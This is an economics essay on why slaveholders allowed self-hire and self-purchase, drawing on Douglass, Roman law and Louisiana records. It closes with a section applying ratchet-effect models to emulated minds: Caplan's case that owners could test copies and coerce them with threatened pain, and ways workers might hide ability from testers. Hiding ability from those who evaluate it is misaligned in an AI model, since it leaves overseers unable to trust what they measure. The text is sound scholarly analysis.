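Frederick Douglass, later an abolitionist, worked as a caulker in Baltimore in the 1830s. Thomas Auld legally owned him, and Thomas's brother Hugh managed him and took his wages. In *Narrative of the Life of Frederick Douglass, an American Slave* (1845), Douglass describes Hugh counting the money each week and asking, "Is this all?" When Douglass brought him six dollars, Hugh sometimes gave him back six cents as encouragement. Douglass took the coins as an admission that he had a right to the whole sum, and they made him more discontented.

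In the spring of 1838 Douglass asked Thomas to let him hire his own time. Thomas refused, saying correctly that the request was a trick to help him escape. About two months later Douglass asked Hugh, without mentioning Thomas's refusal, and Hugh agreed after some thought. Hugh may have been less cautious because he collected the weekly money, while Thomas, as the owner, would bear the loss if Douglass escaped.

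Douglass had to pay Hugh three dollars at the end of every week, find his own work, and buy his own board, clothing and caulking tools. Board cost $2.50 a week. He put his regular weekly expenses, including the fee, at about six dollars, which implies roughly 50 cents for clothing and tools. He had been earning $1.50 a day, the top rate for an experienced caulker. At that rate, he needed four days of work a week to break even.

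The table compares this with the earlier arrangement, in which Hugh took all of Douglass's wages and supported him. It assumes that this support had cost Hugh three dollars a week, the same amount Douglass now spent on himself.

| Days worked | Wages | Left for Hugh before | Left for Hugh under self-hire | Left for Douglass under self-hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $3 | $0 | $3 | −$3 |
| 4 | $6 | $3 | $3 | $0 |
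| 6 | $9 | $6 | $3 | $3 |

Before self-hire, Douglass had usually brought home six or seven dollars a week, so Hugh had been clearing about three or four, and probably somewhat more, since feeding one extra person at home costs less than paying for board. Hugh therefore seems to have accepted slightly less money on average in return for being paid whatever the weather. He also no longer had to look after Douglass. Douglass thought the bargain decidedly favored Hugh. It moved all the risk of bad weather onto Douglass, whose trade could be done well only when it was dry.

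Frederick Douglass worked nights as well as days and saved a little every week from May to August. In his second autobiography, *My Bondage and My Freedom* (1855), he writes that Hugh Auld had "armed my love of liberty with a lash and a driver" more effective than any he had known before.

One Saturday in August, Douglass's work ran late. He had promised to go with friends to a camp meeting, a religious gathering outside the city, so he left without delivering the three dollars and stayed a day longer than he had planned. When he came to pay, Hugh was furious and asked how he dared leave the city without permission. Douglass replied that he had hired his time and did not know he had to ask where to spend it. Hugh told him that he had to show himself every Saturday night. The weekly payment had evidently also been Hugh's way of checking that Douglass was still in Baltimore. Hugh ended the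 arrangement immediately, saying that he would next hear that Douglass had run away.

Douglass brought his tools home as ordered, and then did no work for a week. Hugh raged but did not hit him, and said that from then on he would find work for Douglass himself. Douglass chose September 3 as the day he would escape. To avoid suspicion, he found a job early on Monday morning and brought Hugh nearly nine dollars that week. The next week he brought nine, and Hugh was so pleased that he gave him 25 cents. In the third week he worked four days and handed over six dollars. The following Monday he left for New York.

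Douglass was working hard because he meant to leave, but Hugh took his good wages as a sign of contentment. Douglass called it a blessing that "the tyrant may not always know the thoughts and purposes of his victim". Thomas had been right that self-hire would help Douglass pay for an escape, but Douglass also wrote that losing the arrangement made him leave sooner.

### Renting slaves out and paying for extra work

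The phrase "hiring time" covered several arrangements, as the encyclopedia article *Hiring Time for Wages* points out. Often the owner chose an employer, rented the slave to him and collected the rent, while the employer supervised the work. The slave then gained nothing by working harder unless the employer offered him something for it. Zaborney argues in *Slaves for Hire* that this kind of hiring was widespread in both rural and urban Virginia, and that it strengthened slavery. Earlier scholars had thought that hiring benefited the slave and weakened slavery. Their view seems more plausible for a man in Douglass's position than for one whose owner had rented him to a farmer for the year.

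Some factories paid slaves for work beyond the required amount. Moes cites a tobacco manufacturer who said that almost every slave in his plant earned at least $5 a month for himself, and some earned as much as $28. Even in a month without rain, Douglass could have kept only about $13. But the manufacturer still controlled the regular working day, and his slaves were residual claimants only for work beyond it.

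### Illegal and common

Self-hire was quite common in Baltimore, according to Douglass, and owners in New Orleans allowed it too. Nobody has a reliable count, since the practice was often illegal and arrests varied with how strictly the authorities enforced the law each year. Virginia passed a law against slaves "going at large" in 1793. North Carolina also prohibited owners from letting slaves hire their own time. *laws concerning slaves*, a page on the history of Wilson County, mentions that a grand jury there indicted a man named Dennis for self-hire in 1859.

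According to the Library of Virginia, Richmond's city court fined John Timberlake $35 in 1827 over his slave York Oliver, who had spent two or three years selling crabs, chickens and other goods at the Old Market. Witnesses had seen Oliver opening oysters and directing several other people, some of them slaves. The court had already fined Timberlake once for this. At a fee like Hugh Auld's, an owner would earn back $35 in twelve weeks. In other cases the fine was $10 or $20, so the fines worked more like an occasional tax than a prohibition.

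The slave had more to lose. He stayed in jail until someone paid the fine and the jail fees, and the city could auction him if nobody did. In 1847 officials advertised a woman named Dinah for sale because her owner had not paid $10. They got no bids, so they released her.

Richmond offered informers a share of the fines, and in 1844 one man stood to collect two-thirds of what an owner owed. Even so, some people ignored the law for years. One person wrote to the court to complain that a guardian kept letting a child's slave, Jacob, hire himself out despite repeated warnings. The writer had already spent $50 to $100 getting Jacob out of such situations. In 1857 the city council again prohibited owners from letting slaves hire themselves out, collect their own wages or pay for their own board, which suggests that the law of 1793 had not worked.

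Many of the people who made and enforced the rules were slaveholders. Müller (2020), in *Cities of refuge*, finds that 87 percent of white households in Charleston held slaves in 1830, and that the city's laws contained many provisions that served slaveholders. Charleston required slaves who worked for anyone but their owners to wear badges. Owners often neglected to get the badges, so the police kept locking up local slaves and free Black people as suspected runaways.

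White workers had the opposite interest. They resented competition from Black workers, slave or free, and according to Moes they succeeded everywhere in getting laws passed against self-hire. But enforcing those laws meant taking income away from slaveholders, who were usually richer and better connected than the white workers.

### The Roman peculium

Roman law allowed masters to let slaves run businesses. They did so through the peculium, a fund of money or goods that a slave managed and his master legally owned. It could include other slaves, and anything the slave added to it also belonged to the master. *Peculium, freedom, citizenship* (Roth 2010) describes a long disagreement about what the fund was for. Some historians emphasize its use in business, while others think most slaves needed it just to feed and clothe themselves. Roth argues that slaves also typically used it to pay for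 their freedom when a master freed them during his lifetime. Historians have usually held that most of these funds were tiny and that few farm slaves had one, though Roth disputes the second point.

A supplier would hesitate to give credit to someone who owned nothing, and under the old civil law a slave's contracts could not bind his master. From about the second century BC, Roman magistrates called praetors gave creditors ways to sue the master. *Agency Problems and Organizational Costs in Slave-Run Businesses* (Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci, 2020) explains that the master's liability rose with his involvement in the business.

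Suppose a slave's fund consisted of goods worth 100, all invested in his trade, and he owed 40 to his master and 120 to suppliers. If the master did not know about the trading, he could deduct his own 40 first, leaving 60 for the suppliers. If he knew and let it continue, he had to share the 100 with the suppliers in proportion to what each was owed, so he got 25 and they got 75. If he had authorized the debts or appointed the slave to run the business, the suppliers could claim the full 120 from the master, who would lose the fund and another 20.

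This gave Roman masters a reason not to watch too closely, since knowing more about a slave's shop could increase what the master owed. A planter, by contrast, could use what he learned about his slaves to demand more from them.

Leaving a slave to run a business alone was risky. Roman jurists discussed a slave who had permission to buy another slave for eight gold coins and paid more, and one who borrowed money supposedly for his master's benefit and spent it on something else. In the first case, they charged the extra cost to the fund, not to the master's other property. A slave manager could also own slaves, who could run businesses that neither he nor the master knew about. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci think these problems and lenders' caution help explain why slave-run businesses generally stayed small. Critics doubt that many slaves managed such businesses.

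York Oliver directed his oyster sellers in Richmond. Roman law would have provided for this arrangement, but Virginia fined his owner for it.

### Why owners kept title

An owner who had given up this much control could also have sold the slave his freedom in installments. Barzel suggests that owners kept title because it made the fee cheaper to collect. He also suggests that some slaves preferred self-hire to full freedom, perhaps because free Black people had a precarious position and no master to protect them. Douglass, at least, did not prefer self-hire to freedom. As evidence that self-hire saved on policing, Barzel quotes Stampp's remark that most slaves eagerly accepted it when offered it. This is weak evidence, because a slave would have welcomed the offer whatever the owner's reason for making it.

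Douglass's case shows how title could help with collection. An ordinary creditor could not threaten to whip a man for paying his three dollars late. But title also allowed Hugh Auld to cancel the arrangement in anger. Auld got nothing the following week, and within a month Douglass had escaped. A creditor who could only collect would probably have accepted the late payment and continued the arrangement.

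Comparing Rome with the American South offers a rough test of Barzel's explanation. If title mattered mainly as a way to collect payments, owners should have held on to it more tightly where collecting from freed slaves was harder. According to Moes, Roman masters could require freed slaves to keep working for them, and they freed a great many. Southern states often required freed slaves to leave, which would have made it hard to collect installments from them, and Southern owners did hold on to title more tightly. Moes gives more weight to racial prejudice, which would have had the same effect.

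Another explanation is that slaves won self-hire by bargaining. Douglass had to ask twice and argue his case. In 1800 a Virginia owner, Thomas Woodson, let a man called Bob look for work in Richmond, where Bob's wife lived. The Library of Virginia suggests that Woodson may have wanted to avoid losing Bob's labor when he visited her. Moes quotes a newspaper in Athens, Georgia, which wrote that slaves "make large offers for their time".

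Bargaining is largely compatible with Barzel's account of why owners made concessions, because slaves bargained mainly with the effort that owners could not force out of them. Bargaining may explain the size of the fee better than Barzel's account does. Hugh had been the foreman of a shipyard where Douglass caulked, so he knew what a good caulker could earn. Douglass expected to clear a dollar or two a week after paying him, so Hugh could probably have charged four dollars instead of three. Perhaps he was allowing for rain, or perhaps he thought Douglass would not work as hard for less. Douglass's leverage was still limited, since stopping work for a week cost Hugh money but did not win the arrangement back.

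## Self-purchase: why owners sold slaves to themselves, and who was freed

Frederick Douglass ran away from slavery in Baltimore. Other slaves saved money and offered to buy themselves from their owners. Emanuel Quivers, a foreman at the Tredegar Iron Works in Richmond, earned $1.25 a day. Moes reports that Quivers bought himself, his wife and four children within four years.

At 300 working days a year, Quivers would have earned $1,500 in that time. Unless he had other money, he cannot have paid more than about $250 a person, even if he spent nothing on himself. Small children were cheap, but healthy adults usually cost much more, so whoever owned the family seems to have accepted a low price. An owner who cared only about wealth could have kept Quivers or sold him to another ironmaster, so it isn't obvious why he would let Quivers buy himself.

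### The highest bidder

Moes thought that economists had overlooked sales of slaves to themselves when they asked whether slavery was profitable. They compared what a slave earned for his owner with what another buyer would offer, but the slave was a possible buyer too, and he would work harder to buy himself than for anything else. In what he calls a cynical vein, Moes writes that a slave could usually outbid anyone because the slave had "a sentimental attachment to his person".

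The carpenter from the earlier examples was worth about 213 to an owner who had to supervise him, and no more to any other buyer. If the hope of freedom leads him to work as hard as he did on self-hire, he has 55 a year left after his upkeep. He could pay up to 468 in present value by handing over all of it for his twenty remaining working years. Any price between 213 and 468 leaves both men better off than supervision does. Since nobody else can sell the carpenter his freedom, the owner can hold out for more than the market price.

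Moes stresses that the comparison is between a slave who hopes for freedom and one who doesn't. It doesn't depend on whether free workers produce less than slaves, as Barzel's model predicts, because a man saving for his freedom is still a slave. He may well work harder than either a free worker or a slave without that hope.

The argument also suggests that high slave prices need not discourage manumission. The most valuable slaves tended to have skills that owners could not fully exploit by force, so they could offer the most for their freedom. Moes points to the Roman Empire, where masters freed slaves in large numbers while slave prices were apparently rising, though he admits that too few prices survive to establish the trend. He also cites the historian William Westermann's finding that Greek slaves paid more for their freedom than they would have sold for. Cole, in *Capitalism and Freedom*,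 doubts this evidence because Westermann seems to have compared only average prices. If the slaves who bought themselves were more skilled than most, they would have sold for more than the average anyway.

### How long to make him wait

An owner who is willing to sell still has to decide how soon. Bodenhorn (2010), in *Manumission in Nineteenth Century Virginia*, describes a model of this choice that the economist Ronald Findlay published in 1975. The owner gets effort from a slave through a mixture of force and pay. The slave saves part of the pay and leaves once he has enough to buy himself. If he saves S a year at an interest rate of r, then after t years he has

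S[(1 + r)^t − 1]/r

At 10 percent interest, a slave who saves 20 a year needs between seven and eight years to save a purchase price of 213. If his owner pays him enough to save 30 a year, he needs less than six. Higher pay gets the owner more effort, but he loses the slave sooner.

A simpler, invented version shows how an owner might weigh the two. Suppose he names a date when the carpenter will go free, and until then takes everything the carpenter makes above his upkeep. The later the date, the less hard the carpenter works.

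| Years until freedom | Yearly gain to the owner | Present value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 55 | 240 |
| 10 | 50 | 307 |
| 15 | 35 | 266 |
| Never (20 years of supervision) | 25 | 213 |

Ten years is the most profitable of these dates. A man six years from freedom works harder, but not for long enough, and freedom fifteen years away is too distant to raise his effort much. The result depends on how quickly the promise of freedom loses its effect as the date moves further away, which no planter can have known very precisely. It also depends on the cost of supervision. If supervision were cheap enough to leave the owner 50 a year, keeping the carpenter for life would be worth about 426 to him, and he would not offer freedom at all.

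Findlay's model does not clearly predict whether more productive slaves should wait longer to buy their freedom. An owner loses more when a more productive slave leaves, but that slave can also save faster and has more to gain from leaving. Bodenhorn notes that the model covers little of the slave's side of the bargain beyond how much of his pay he saves.

### John McDonogh's plan

John McDonogh, a rich and thrifty Louisiana slaveholder, made a collective agreement with all his slaves that they would earn their freedom and their passage to Liberia, the West African settlement for freed Black Americans. They began with Saturday afternoons to work for themselves, and used their savings to buy more of the week from him until they owned all of it.

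Buying time in pieces starts slowly and then speeds up. Suppose that a working week has six days, that each of the eleven half-days left to buy costs $50, and that a slave can save 50 cents from every half-day he already owns. In a fifty-week year, his Saturday afternoons bring in $25, so it takes him two years to buy a second half-day. The third takes one year, and the last takes about nine weeks. In total he needs

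2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/11)

years, or about six. If he could save only 19 cents from each half-day, he would need sixteen years, which is about how long McDonogh's slaves worked under the agreement.

*John McDonogh to Walter Lowrie*, a letter of June 1842, discusses the voyage of the Mariposa, which carried 81 of McDonogh's slaves to Liberia. He later wrote that the agreement had changed them completely, and that their industry had "no bounds but in their physical strength". By his account, they had done more and better work than slaves ordinarily did, and had earned him enough to buy twice as many people as he had sent away.

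Moes uses McDonogh's plan as his main example of profitable manumission on plantations. Cole writes that Fenoaltea showed the story to be apocryphal. But Fenoaltea accepts in a footnote that McDonogh freed his slaves and disputes only what this proves. The slaves were skilled mechanics in a firm that made bricks, built houses and dealt in real estate, so their case is not evidence about field hands. Moes also mentions a Mississippi planter who let slaves buy their freedom in installments, but Fenoaltea traces that story and finds that the planter was almost certainly McDonogh.

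Fenoaltea also notes that McDonogh refused $5,000 for a man who could buy himself for $600, and concludes that the plan was largely philanthropy. The refusal by itself is weaker evidence than it looks, because if McDonogh had already made the agreement, selling the man would have shown about eighty others that they could not trust his word. He would have lost the extra $4,400 from the sale if each of them had then done $55 less work over the remaining years. But this does not explain why he set the price at $600, so Fenoaltea is probably right that profit was not McDonogh's only motive.

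### Money the owner already owned

By law, a slave's savings belonged to his owner. When one of McDonogh's slaves bought a half-day, McDonogh gave up time he owned for money he already owned. Legally he gained nothing, and an owner who cared only about wealth should have kept both.

Barzel's distinction between legal and economic rights offers one explanation for why an owner would sell a slave his freedom instead of taking his savings. Even with a legal right to the savings, the owner would have had to find them before he could take them, and much of the money would never have existed without the prospect of freedom. So the owner had to choose between a payment now and keeping a slave who would work only as hard as an overseer could make him.

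Dari-Mattiacci instead treats manumission as a reward for slaves who have performed well. In his formulas, this reward makes effort worthwhile for the slave, and the owner has already gained years of harder work by the time he grants it. It therefore doesn't matter that the price the slave pays adds nothing to the owner's legal wealth. The owner might equally free a good slave without charging him.

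Louisiana's owners did both. Cole uses databases that the historian Gwendolyn Hall's team compiled from every available document on slavery there up to 1820. The databases contain about 100,000 records of slave sales and other transactions, and about 4,060 records of manumissions. The table shows the main ways slaves became free, as percentages of all manumissions in each place and period.

| | New Orleans, 1725–1804 | New Orleans, 1804–1820 | Rural, 1725–1804 | Rural, 1804–1820 |
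|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave bought himself | 19.5 | 14.9 | 10.3 | 8.3 |
| Someone else bought him | 22.2 | 16.5 | 11.2 | 25.0 |
| Free grant by living owner | 33.7 | 47.6 | 51.6 | 43.8 |
| Owner's will | 15.1 | 9.7 | 13.3 | 11.5 |

The free grants fit Dari-Mattiacci's account better than Barzel's. Of the 1,624 made by living owners, 511 mention the slave's good service and only 16 mention a moral motive. The figure for service may be too high, since owners generally had to give some respectable reason, and 1,031 of the grants give no reason.

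Purchases by other people raise no such puzzle. If a free woman bought her brother, her money had never belonged to his owner, so the owner was making an ordinary sale. Such purchases were more common than self-purchase in every column, and in nine out of ten cases the buyer was a relative.

Some courts also gave slaves' savings some protection. In 1845 North Carolina's supreme court refused to let a dead owner's estate take the profits from cotton that his slaves had grown on their own plots. Bodenhorn thinks the judges saw that the system of rewards might collapse if slaves learned their savings were unsafe.

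### Looking worthless

If an owner will sell a slave his freedom for whatever the slave seems to be worth, the slave gains by seeming to be worth less. The executor of an estate told Olmsted about a very smart slave who ought to have earned the estate $150 a year. One year, his wages came to $18 and his medical care cost $45. After trying everything else, the executor offered him his freedom for what Olmsted remembered as $400. The man soon paid, with money from extra work in a tobacco factory and some help from a free brother in Philadelphia.

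The case supports Moes, because the hope of freedom got the slave to work when nothing else had. Barzel quotes it as a possible example of a slave who malingered to lower his price. At 10 percent interest, $150 a year for twenty years is worth about $1,277. A slave who loses his owner $27 a year is worth nothing, so $400 looks like a good offer. He may really have been ill, although he recovered remarkably fast.

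Owners understood that a slave could misbehave on purpose to get his freedom cheaply. The archdeacon of Barbados said that slaves would do this, and gave it as one reason for the resistance to self-purchase there. Barzel points out that an owner could prevent it by announcing that he would never sell anyone his freedom, but he would then lose the extra effort that the hope of freedom produced.

This is the ratchet effect again, with a rising price in place of a rising quota. Rice planters dealt with it by setting a fixed task, and an owner could likewise set the price early and keep it fixed. A man who knew his price would stay at $600 whatever he did had a strong reason to earn the money quickly.

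### Why a slave might believe the promise

A slave would save toward a fixed price only if he trusted his owner to honor it. Once the slave had paid in full, the owner could keep the money and refuse to free him, and in most places no court would make the owner do otherwise. In *A Letter of John McDonogh, on African Colonization, 1842*, McDonogh recounts telling his slaves beforehand that the plan could not succeed without complete confidence on both sides.

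Selling time by the half-day helped to create that confidence. McDonogh's slaves did not have to trust him with everything for sixteen years, because they could see after the first purchase whether he let them keep the time they had bought. They could also watch how he treated the others. Any owner of many slaves therefore has a reason to keep his word, as long as the slaves remember what he did. An owner who could reset them might prevent them from remembering.

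Most owners who freed slaves were not in McDonogh's position. Bodenhorn cites a study of Virginia in which the average owner who freed slaves had fewer than ten and freed three. Someone who owned two people and cheated one risked losing only the other's effort. According to Lafayette College's *42 more former McDonogh slaves leave for Liberia*, McDonogh's estate still had people to free in 1859, nine years after he died, so at least some of the promises made in his name had to remain in force after his death.

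Roman masters had another reason to be careful when bargaining over a slave's freedom. Koops (2020), in *The Practice of Manumission through Negotiated Conditions in Imperial Rome*, describes the murder of Pedanius Secundus, the prefect of the city, by one of his slaves in AD 61. Tacitus gives two possible motives: a quarrel over a lover, or Pedanius's refusal to free the slave after agreeing on a price. Koops thinks Tacitus leaned toward the broken bargain. The law prescribed death for every slave under the murdered man's roof, so the lives of the other slaves in the house could also depend on whether the master kept such a bargain.

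Roman law did little to enforce a simple promise between master and slave. Under the emperor Diocletian, one ruling held that a mistress who had agreed to free a slave after a certain period did not have to. Another held only that a governor should urge a master who had taken a slave's money to keep his word. Masters and slaves therefore used firmer arrangements. A master could write the terms into his will, which gave the slave a legally recognized claim if the master died first, or a trusted third party could join the deal. Koops raises the possibility that some masters cheated and relied on the good reputation of the rest.

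In Maryland, some slaveholders made a business of brokering manumissions. A slave whose owner would not bargain could offer a broker several years of hard work in exchange for freedom. The broker bought him and filed a deed with the county court that bound the broker to free him on a set date, so the slave could trust the broker's promise. The broker could rely on the slave's promise because, as his owner, he could sell him if he did not work as agreed.

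Sometimes the owner had to trust the slave. Moes mentions an owner who let a slave go to California to mine gold. The man soon sent back $1,500 for his freedom, though he was some two thousand miles away and could probably have kept the gold. Alexander Hays went free on credit. His owner had bought him for $300, and Hays paid $550 plus interest after seven years of freedom.

The strongest guarantee was a legal right to buy freedom, which slaves in Spanish colonies had under a system called coartación, whether or not their owners agreed. In Cuba, a slave who made a first payment could have his price fixed, and his owner could not raise it afterward. In Spanish Louisiana, a slave could sue if he and his owner disagreed about the price. Each side and the court provided an assessor, and the slave went free on paying the assessed value. Cole cites the historian Kimberly Hanger's estimate that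 about one case in seven needed a court to set the price.

When the United States took over Louisiana in 1803, slaves lost the right to sue for their freedom. Cole uses the change to test whether owners charged more for freedom once slaves could no longer sue. He compares the market prices of slaves aged thirty and over with the prices paid to free similar slaves. The two were about the same under Spanish rule, but freedom cost roughly 17 to 20 percent more under American rule.

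This is the best evidence for Moes's claim that slaves could outbid other buyers. It also counts against the idea that the price meant nothing to the owner, because he would hardly have charged a premium if he regarded the money as already his. But one of Cole's comparisons includes only 58 American-era manumissions. As a check, Cole assigned years to the two periods at random, and a premium as large as 17 percent turned up about 7 percent of the time.

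A 20 percent premium would raise the carpenter's price from 213 to about 255, far below the 468 he could pay at most. Perhaps owners did not know how much slaves could pay, or perhaps they saw that a price near the limit would leave slaves little to hope for.

Manumissions per slave sale also fell by about two-thirds after the Americans took over. The loss of the right to sue probably contributed, but other rules changed too. An 1807 law prohibited owners from freeing most slaves under thirty.

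### Whom owners freed

If owners used freedom to reward effort they could not see, they should mostly have freed people whose work was hard to monitor. Dari-Mattiacci tests this with Louisiana records from 1725 to 1820, using his own classification of the slaves' occupations. He finds 61 freed people against 4,519 slaves (1.3 percent) in jobs that were hard to monitor, and 10 against 4,226 (0.2 percent) in jobs that were easy to monitor. If both groups had had the same chance of being freed, the 71 freed people would have divided about 37 to 34, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

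His figures for Suriname show the same pattern. Most slaves in this Dutch colony worked on plantations, but laborers were only 3 percent of the slaves whom owners freed between 1832 and 1863.

The Louisiana figures are limited because they cover so few of the people who became free. Cole, who appears to use the same records, finds an occupation or skill in fewer than 2 percent of the manumission documents, against almost 9 percent of the slave documents, and thinks this is too few for detailed claims. A clerk writing freedom papers may have been more inclined to note that a man was a carpenter than that he was a laborer. That habit could easily account for some of the difference. It seems unlikely to account for all of it, because it would have to be nearly six times as strong in the manumission papers as in the other documents.

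The figures also depend on how jobs are sorted. Whether a cook's effort is hard to observe is a matter of judgment, and reclassifying a few common occupations could move many of the slaves from one group to the other. However the jobs are sorted, the figures cannot distinguish Dari-Mattiacci's theory from Fenoaltea's.

Kinship is a more serious problem. Cole reports that the documents openly describe 177 of the roughly 2,300 slaves freed without payment as their owner's children, and Hall's investigators concluded that 582 probably were. Simon Macour freed one of them, Genevieve, and her brother Nicolas in his will in 1779. His widow and white son protested without success. The records classify 39 percent of freed people as "mulatto", compared with 6 percent of slaves in general. Women made up 63 percent of the freed and 44 percent of the others.

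Closeness to an owner could produce the occupational pattern even without kinship. According to a historian of Barbados whom Barzel quotes, domestic servants and tradesmen in the West Indies had better chances of manumission than field hands because they had more personal contact with their owners and more opportunities to earn cash. A butler may be hard to monitor, but his personal contact with his owner could also lead the owner to free him in a will.

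Roman evidence is more plentiful but no easier to interpret. About three-quarters of the funerary inscriptions in the city of Rome concern former slaves. In a study of more than 1,800 such inscriptions, the historian Géza Alföldy found that most of the former slaves had been freed before thirty, or at the latest by forty, and concluded that nearly every slave could expect to be freed by that age. His critics replied that families were more likely to put up a stone for someone who died young, and that only successful freed people could afford one. Koops accepts that the epitaphs are not a fair sample, but thinks they show that early manumission was normal for a certain class of slaves, especially the skilled and the trusted. Too little evidence survives to say how often masters freed farm workers.

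Some of these trusted slaves held information their masters lacked. In AD 142 a cavalryman named Antonius Silvanus made a will that freed his slave Cronion if Cronion had handled everything properly and handed it over to the heir. Koops argues that Cronion probably kept his master's accounts and that the will required him to settle them, whereas an earlier reading took his freedom as a reward for faithful service. The heir could not know what the estate contained unless Cronion told him. Cronion would gain his freedom by giving an honest account, but would remain a slave if he was caught lying.

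Bodenhorn's Virginia data describe the people but contain no usable information on their occupations. County clerks had to register free Black residents, and he found 745 entries complete enough to estimate how much of each person's life had been spent in slavery. Taller people, men and people of mixed race had gained their freedom sooner. He takes height as a sign of strength and health, and argues that more productive slaves were freed earlier because they could offer their owners more. This fits Moes's view that owners had the most to gain by selling freedom to valuable slaves. The finding about mixed race could reflect either skill or kinship, and he cannot separate them.

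The abstract of the published version, *Manumission in nineteenth-century Virginia* (Bodenhorn 2011), lists somewhat different advantages. Mixed-race slaves, slaves in the tobacco-growing Piedmont and women with female owners were younger when they became free. The abstract does not mention height, so the link between strength and early freedom probably deserves less weight.

### Laws against letting people go

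All these comparisons concern a small minority. Moes counts thousands of self-purchases in the South but calls them insignificant beside the natural growth of the slave population. The share of former slaves who had bought themselves varies widely between surviving counts. It was 476 of 1,129 in two districts of Cincinnati in 1835, but only 344 of the roughly 12,000 people whom the American Colonization Society sent to Africa. People who had paid for their own freedom could more easily choose where to live, and presumably few chose Liberia.

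Legal restrictions may explain the low numbers, even if manumission was profitable for the owners who tried it. Southern legislatures limited the practice, and by the 1850s Louisiana, Arkansas and Maryland had banned it altogether. Cole argues that legislatures would not have needed such laws if owners had never wanted to free anyone. Barzel suggests that one owner's bargain could hurt the others, because a large free Black population would have made it much easier for runaways to hide and so raised other owners' policing costs. Many white southerners also feared revolt, and a growing free Black population undermined the claim that Black people could not look after themselves.

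Moes doubts that law and public opinion explain everything. He thinks many owners disapproved of freeing slaves or never noticed that they could profit by it. That may be true, but it fits poorly with the rest of his argument, which relies on owners recognizing a good price.

Manumission in Virginia fell far more over time than any improvement in owners' monitoring of slaves can explain. Bodenhorn estimates that a slave's chance of being freed was about 10 percent in the 1790s and 2 percent in the 1850s, and he reports in his abstract a marked drop after Nat Turner's revolt of 1831. Comparing manumission across jobs under the same law is therefore a better test of Dari-Mattiacci's theory than counting how many people a whole society freed.

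Where the law restricted manumission, some slaves bought their freedom without legally becoming free. A slave would give his savings to a free Black person he trusted, who bought him and held him as a slave in name only. He could then live as he liked, but he depended completely on his new owner's honesty, and if the owner died, the heirs might claim him as part of the estate.

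## Inspecting an emulated mind: ability, effort and intention

Bryan Caplan explains self-purchase much as Barzel does. In a July 2016 post on the economics site Econlib, he wrote that owners who could not tell how productive their slaves were had a selfish reason to reward them, and that the rewards eventually let some slaves buy their freedom. He explains the better treatment of artisans and city slaves the same way. He doesn't expect the owner of an emulation to have trouble judging its productivity, because the owner could copy the worker and find out what it can do.

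### Caplan's argument

Caplan replied to Hanson that his prediction was less sweeping than Hanson had made it sound. He expects a large majority of ems, not all of them, to be slaves in effect, with little human personality, and he gave his reasons in five steps:

1. Most people would not see ems as human, so the law would not protect them.
2. Biological humans would at first decide which brains to copy and what situation the copies wake up in. Without moral or legal barriers they would follow their own interest, and slavery would be one of their options.
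3. Morals and law aside, the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is imperfect information about their ability, especially if owners can choose docile people to copy.
4. Copying supplies that information. An owner makes a few dozen copies, gives them life-or-death incentives to excel, and sees what they achieve. He then threatens all the copies with horrible pain unless they perform at that level.
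5. Humans would keep control as the em economy grew, because treating ems well would become more and more expensive and docile ems would not organize a rebellion.

Caplan also doubts that ems would be conscious, so he considers this a great outcome for humanity. His reasoning about owners requires only that an em threatened with pain behaves as a person would, whether or not it is conscious.

In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson expects the first ems to be scans of highly paid volunteers at the peak of their careers, in a world that forbids slavery. Such people would be unlikely to volunteer to become slaves. But he concedes that if slavery became legal, copies of a single enslaved em could fill a whole sector of the economy, and everyone else's reluctance would then matter very little.

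The claim about ignorance is the important one for the study of concessions. Caplan had illustrated it a month earlier in an exchange with Hanson on Econlib (2016), where he wrote that an owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output has to kill nine-tenths of his slaves. The example shows what goes wrong when an owner applies one high quota to people of different abilities, though it is a little unfair, since nine-tenths of any group fall below its 90th percentile however well the owner knows them. Copies of one person all start with the same ability, so an owner could set a hard quota that all of them could meet. Caplan expects most ems to descend from a small number of exceptional people, in which case owners would need very few trials.

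### Hiding ability from an owner who has tested it

Trials on copies target the ratchet effect, which gives workers a reason to hide their ability. The effect also occurs in paid work. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) quotes an American tire worker from a 1931 book. The pieceworkers in his department had raised their earnings to $12 a day, and management immediately cut the rate. After that they knew $7 was the most they could get, and they were careful not to do more work than that took.

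The worker in Charness and colleagues' model pays the firm a fixed fee and keeps everything else he produces, much as Douglass did under self-hire. A talented worker can produce 100 at an effort cost of 50, so he would pay a fee of at most 50. A less talented worker can produce 50 at an effort cost of 25, so he would pay at most 25. If the talented worker produces only 50, his effort cost is 12.5.

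Suppose there are two periods of equal length. The firm begins with a fee of 25 and raises it to 50 for anyone who has shown he is talented. The table gives the talented worker's gain after effort and fees.

| | Worker, first period | Worker, second period | Worker's total | Firm's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He shows his ability | 25 | 0 | 25 | 75 |
| He hides it until the second period | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 | 50 |
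| The firm already knows it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The worker earns 12.5 more by hiding his ability than by showing it. A firm that had already tested a copy of him would charge 50 from the start, so he would gain nothing by pretending and the firm's income would double. Most of the increase would come from the worker's income, and the rest would be output that was previously lost because he pretended to be less able.

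Charness and colleagues had people play a game like this for money. Many of the talented workers hid their ability when they were stuck with one firm, but they nearly stopped doing so once people could change partners, even when workers outnumbered firms. A worker who may soon leave gains little by deceiving his current employer. A captive em cannot leave, so an owner who did not run trials could expect it to hide a good deal of its ability.

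The copies in a trial might also hide their ability if they realized how the owner would use the result. In *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, Cardella and Depew (2016) paid participants piece rates for a real task over two periods and warned them that high output in the first would lower the rate in the second. People held back when the warning applied to their own output. They hardly held back when it applied to a group's output, because each person could earn full pay and leave it to others to hold back. When group members could talk beforehand, they held back again.

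A few dozen test copies are in some ways like the group that could not talk. Each would do better in the trial by trying its hardest, whatever this did to the others later. But copies of one person in the same situation would probably reach the same decision without talking, and each would know this, so they might all hold back. The owner would do best not to tell them about the trial. Thomas Stevens, who raced his strongest hands for an old hat, could surprise people this way only a few times before they understood what the race was for. An owner who erases each copy after its trial could keep doing it, because no copy could warn the others.

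### When the signal is never wrong

Suppose better information pushes signal quality, q, toward 1. If effort costs the worker 1 and punishment costs the owner three times as much as reward (k = 3), Dari-Mattiacci's formulas give the following result.

| Signal quality (q) | Smallest threat that works | Expected cost of punishments | Expected cost of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.375 | 1.125 |
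| 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.03 | 1.01 |
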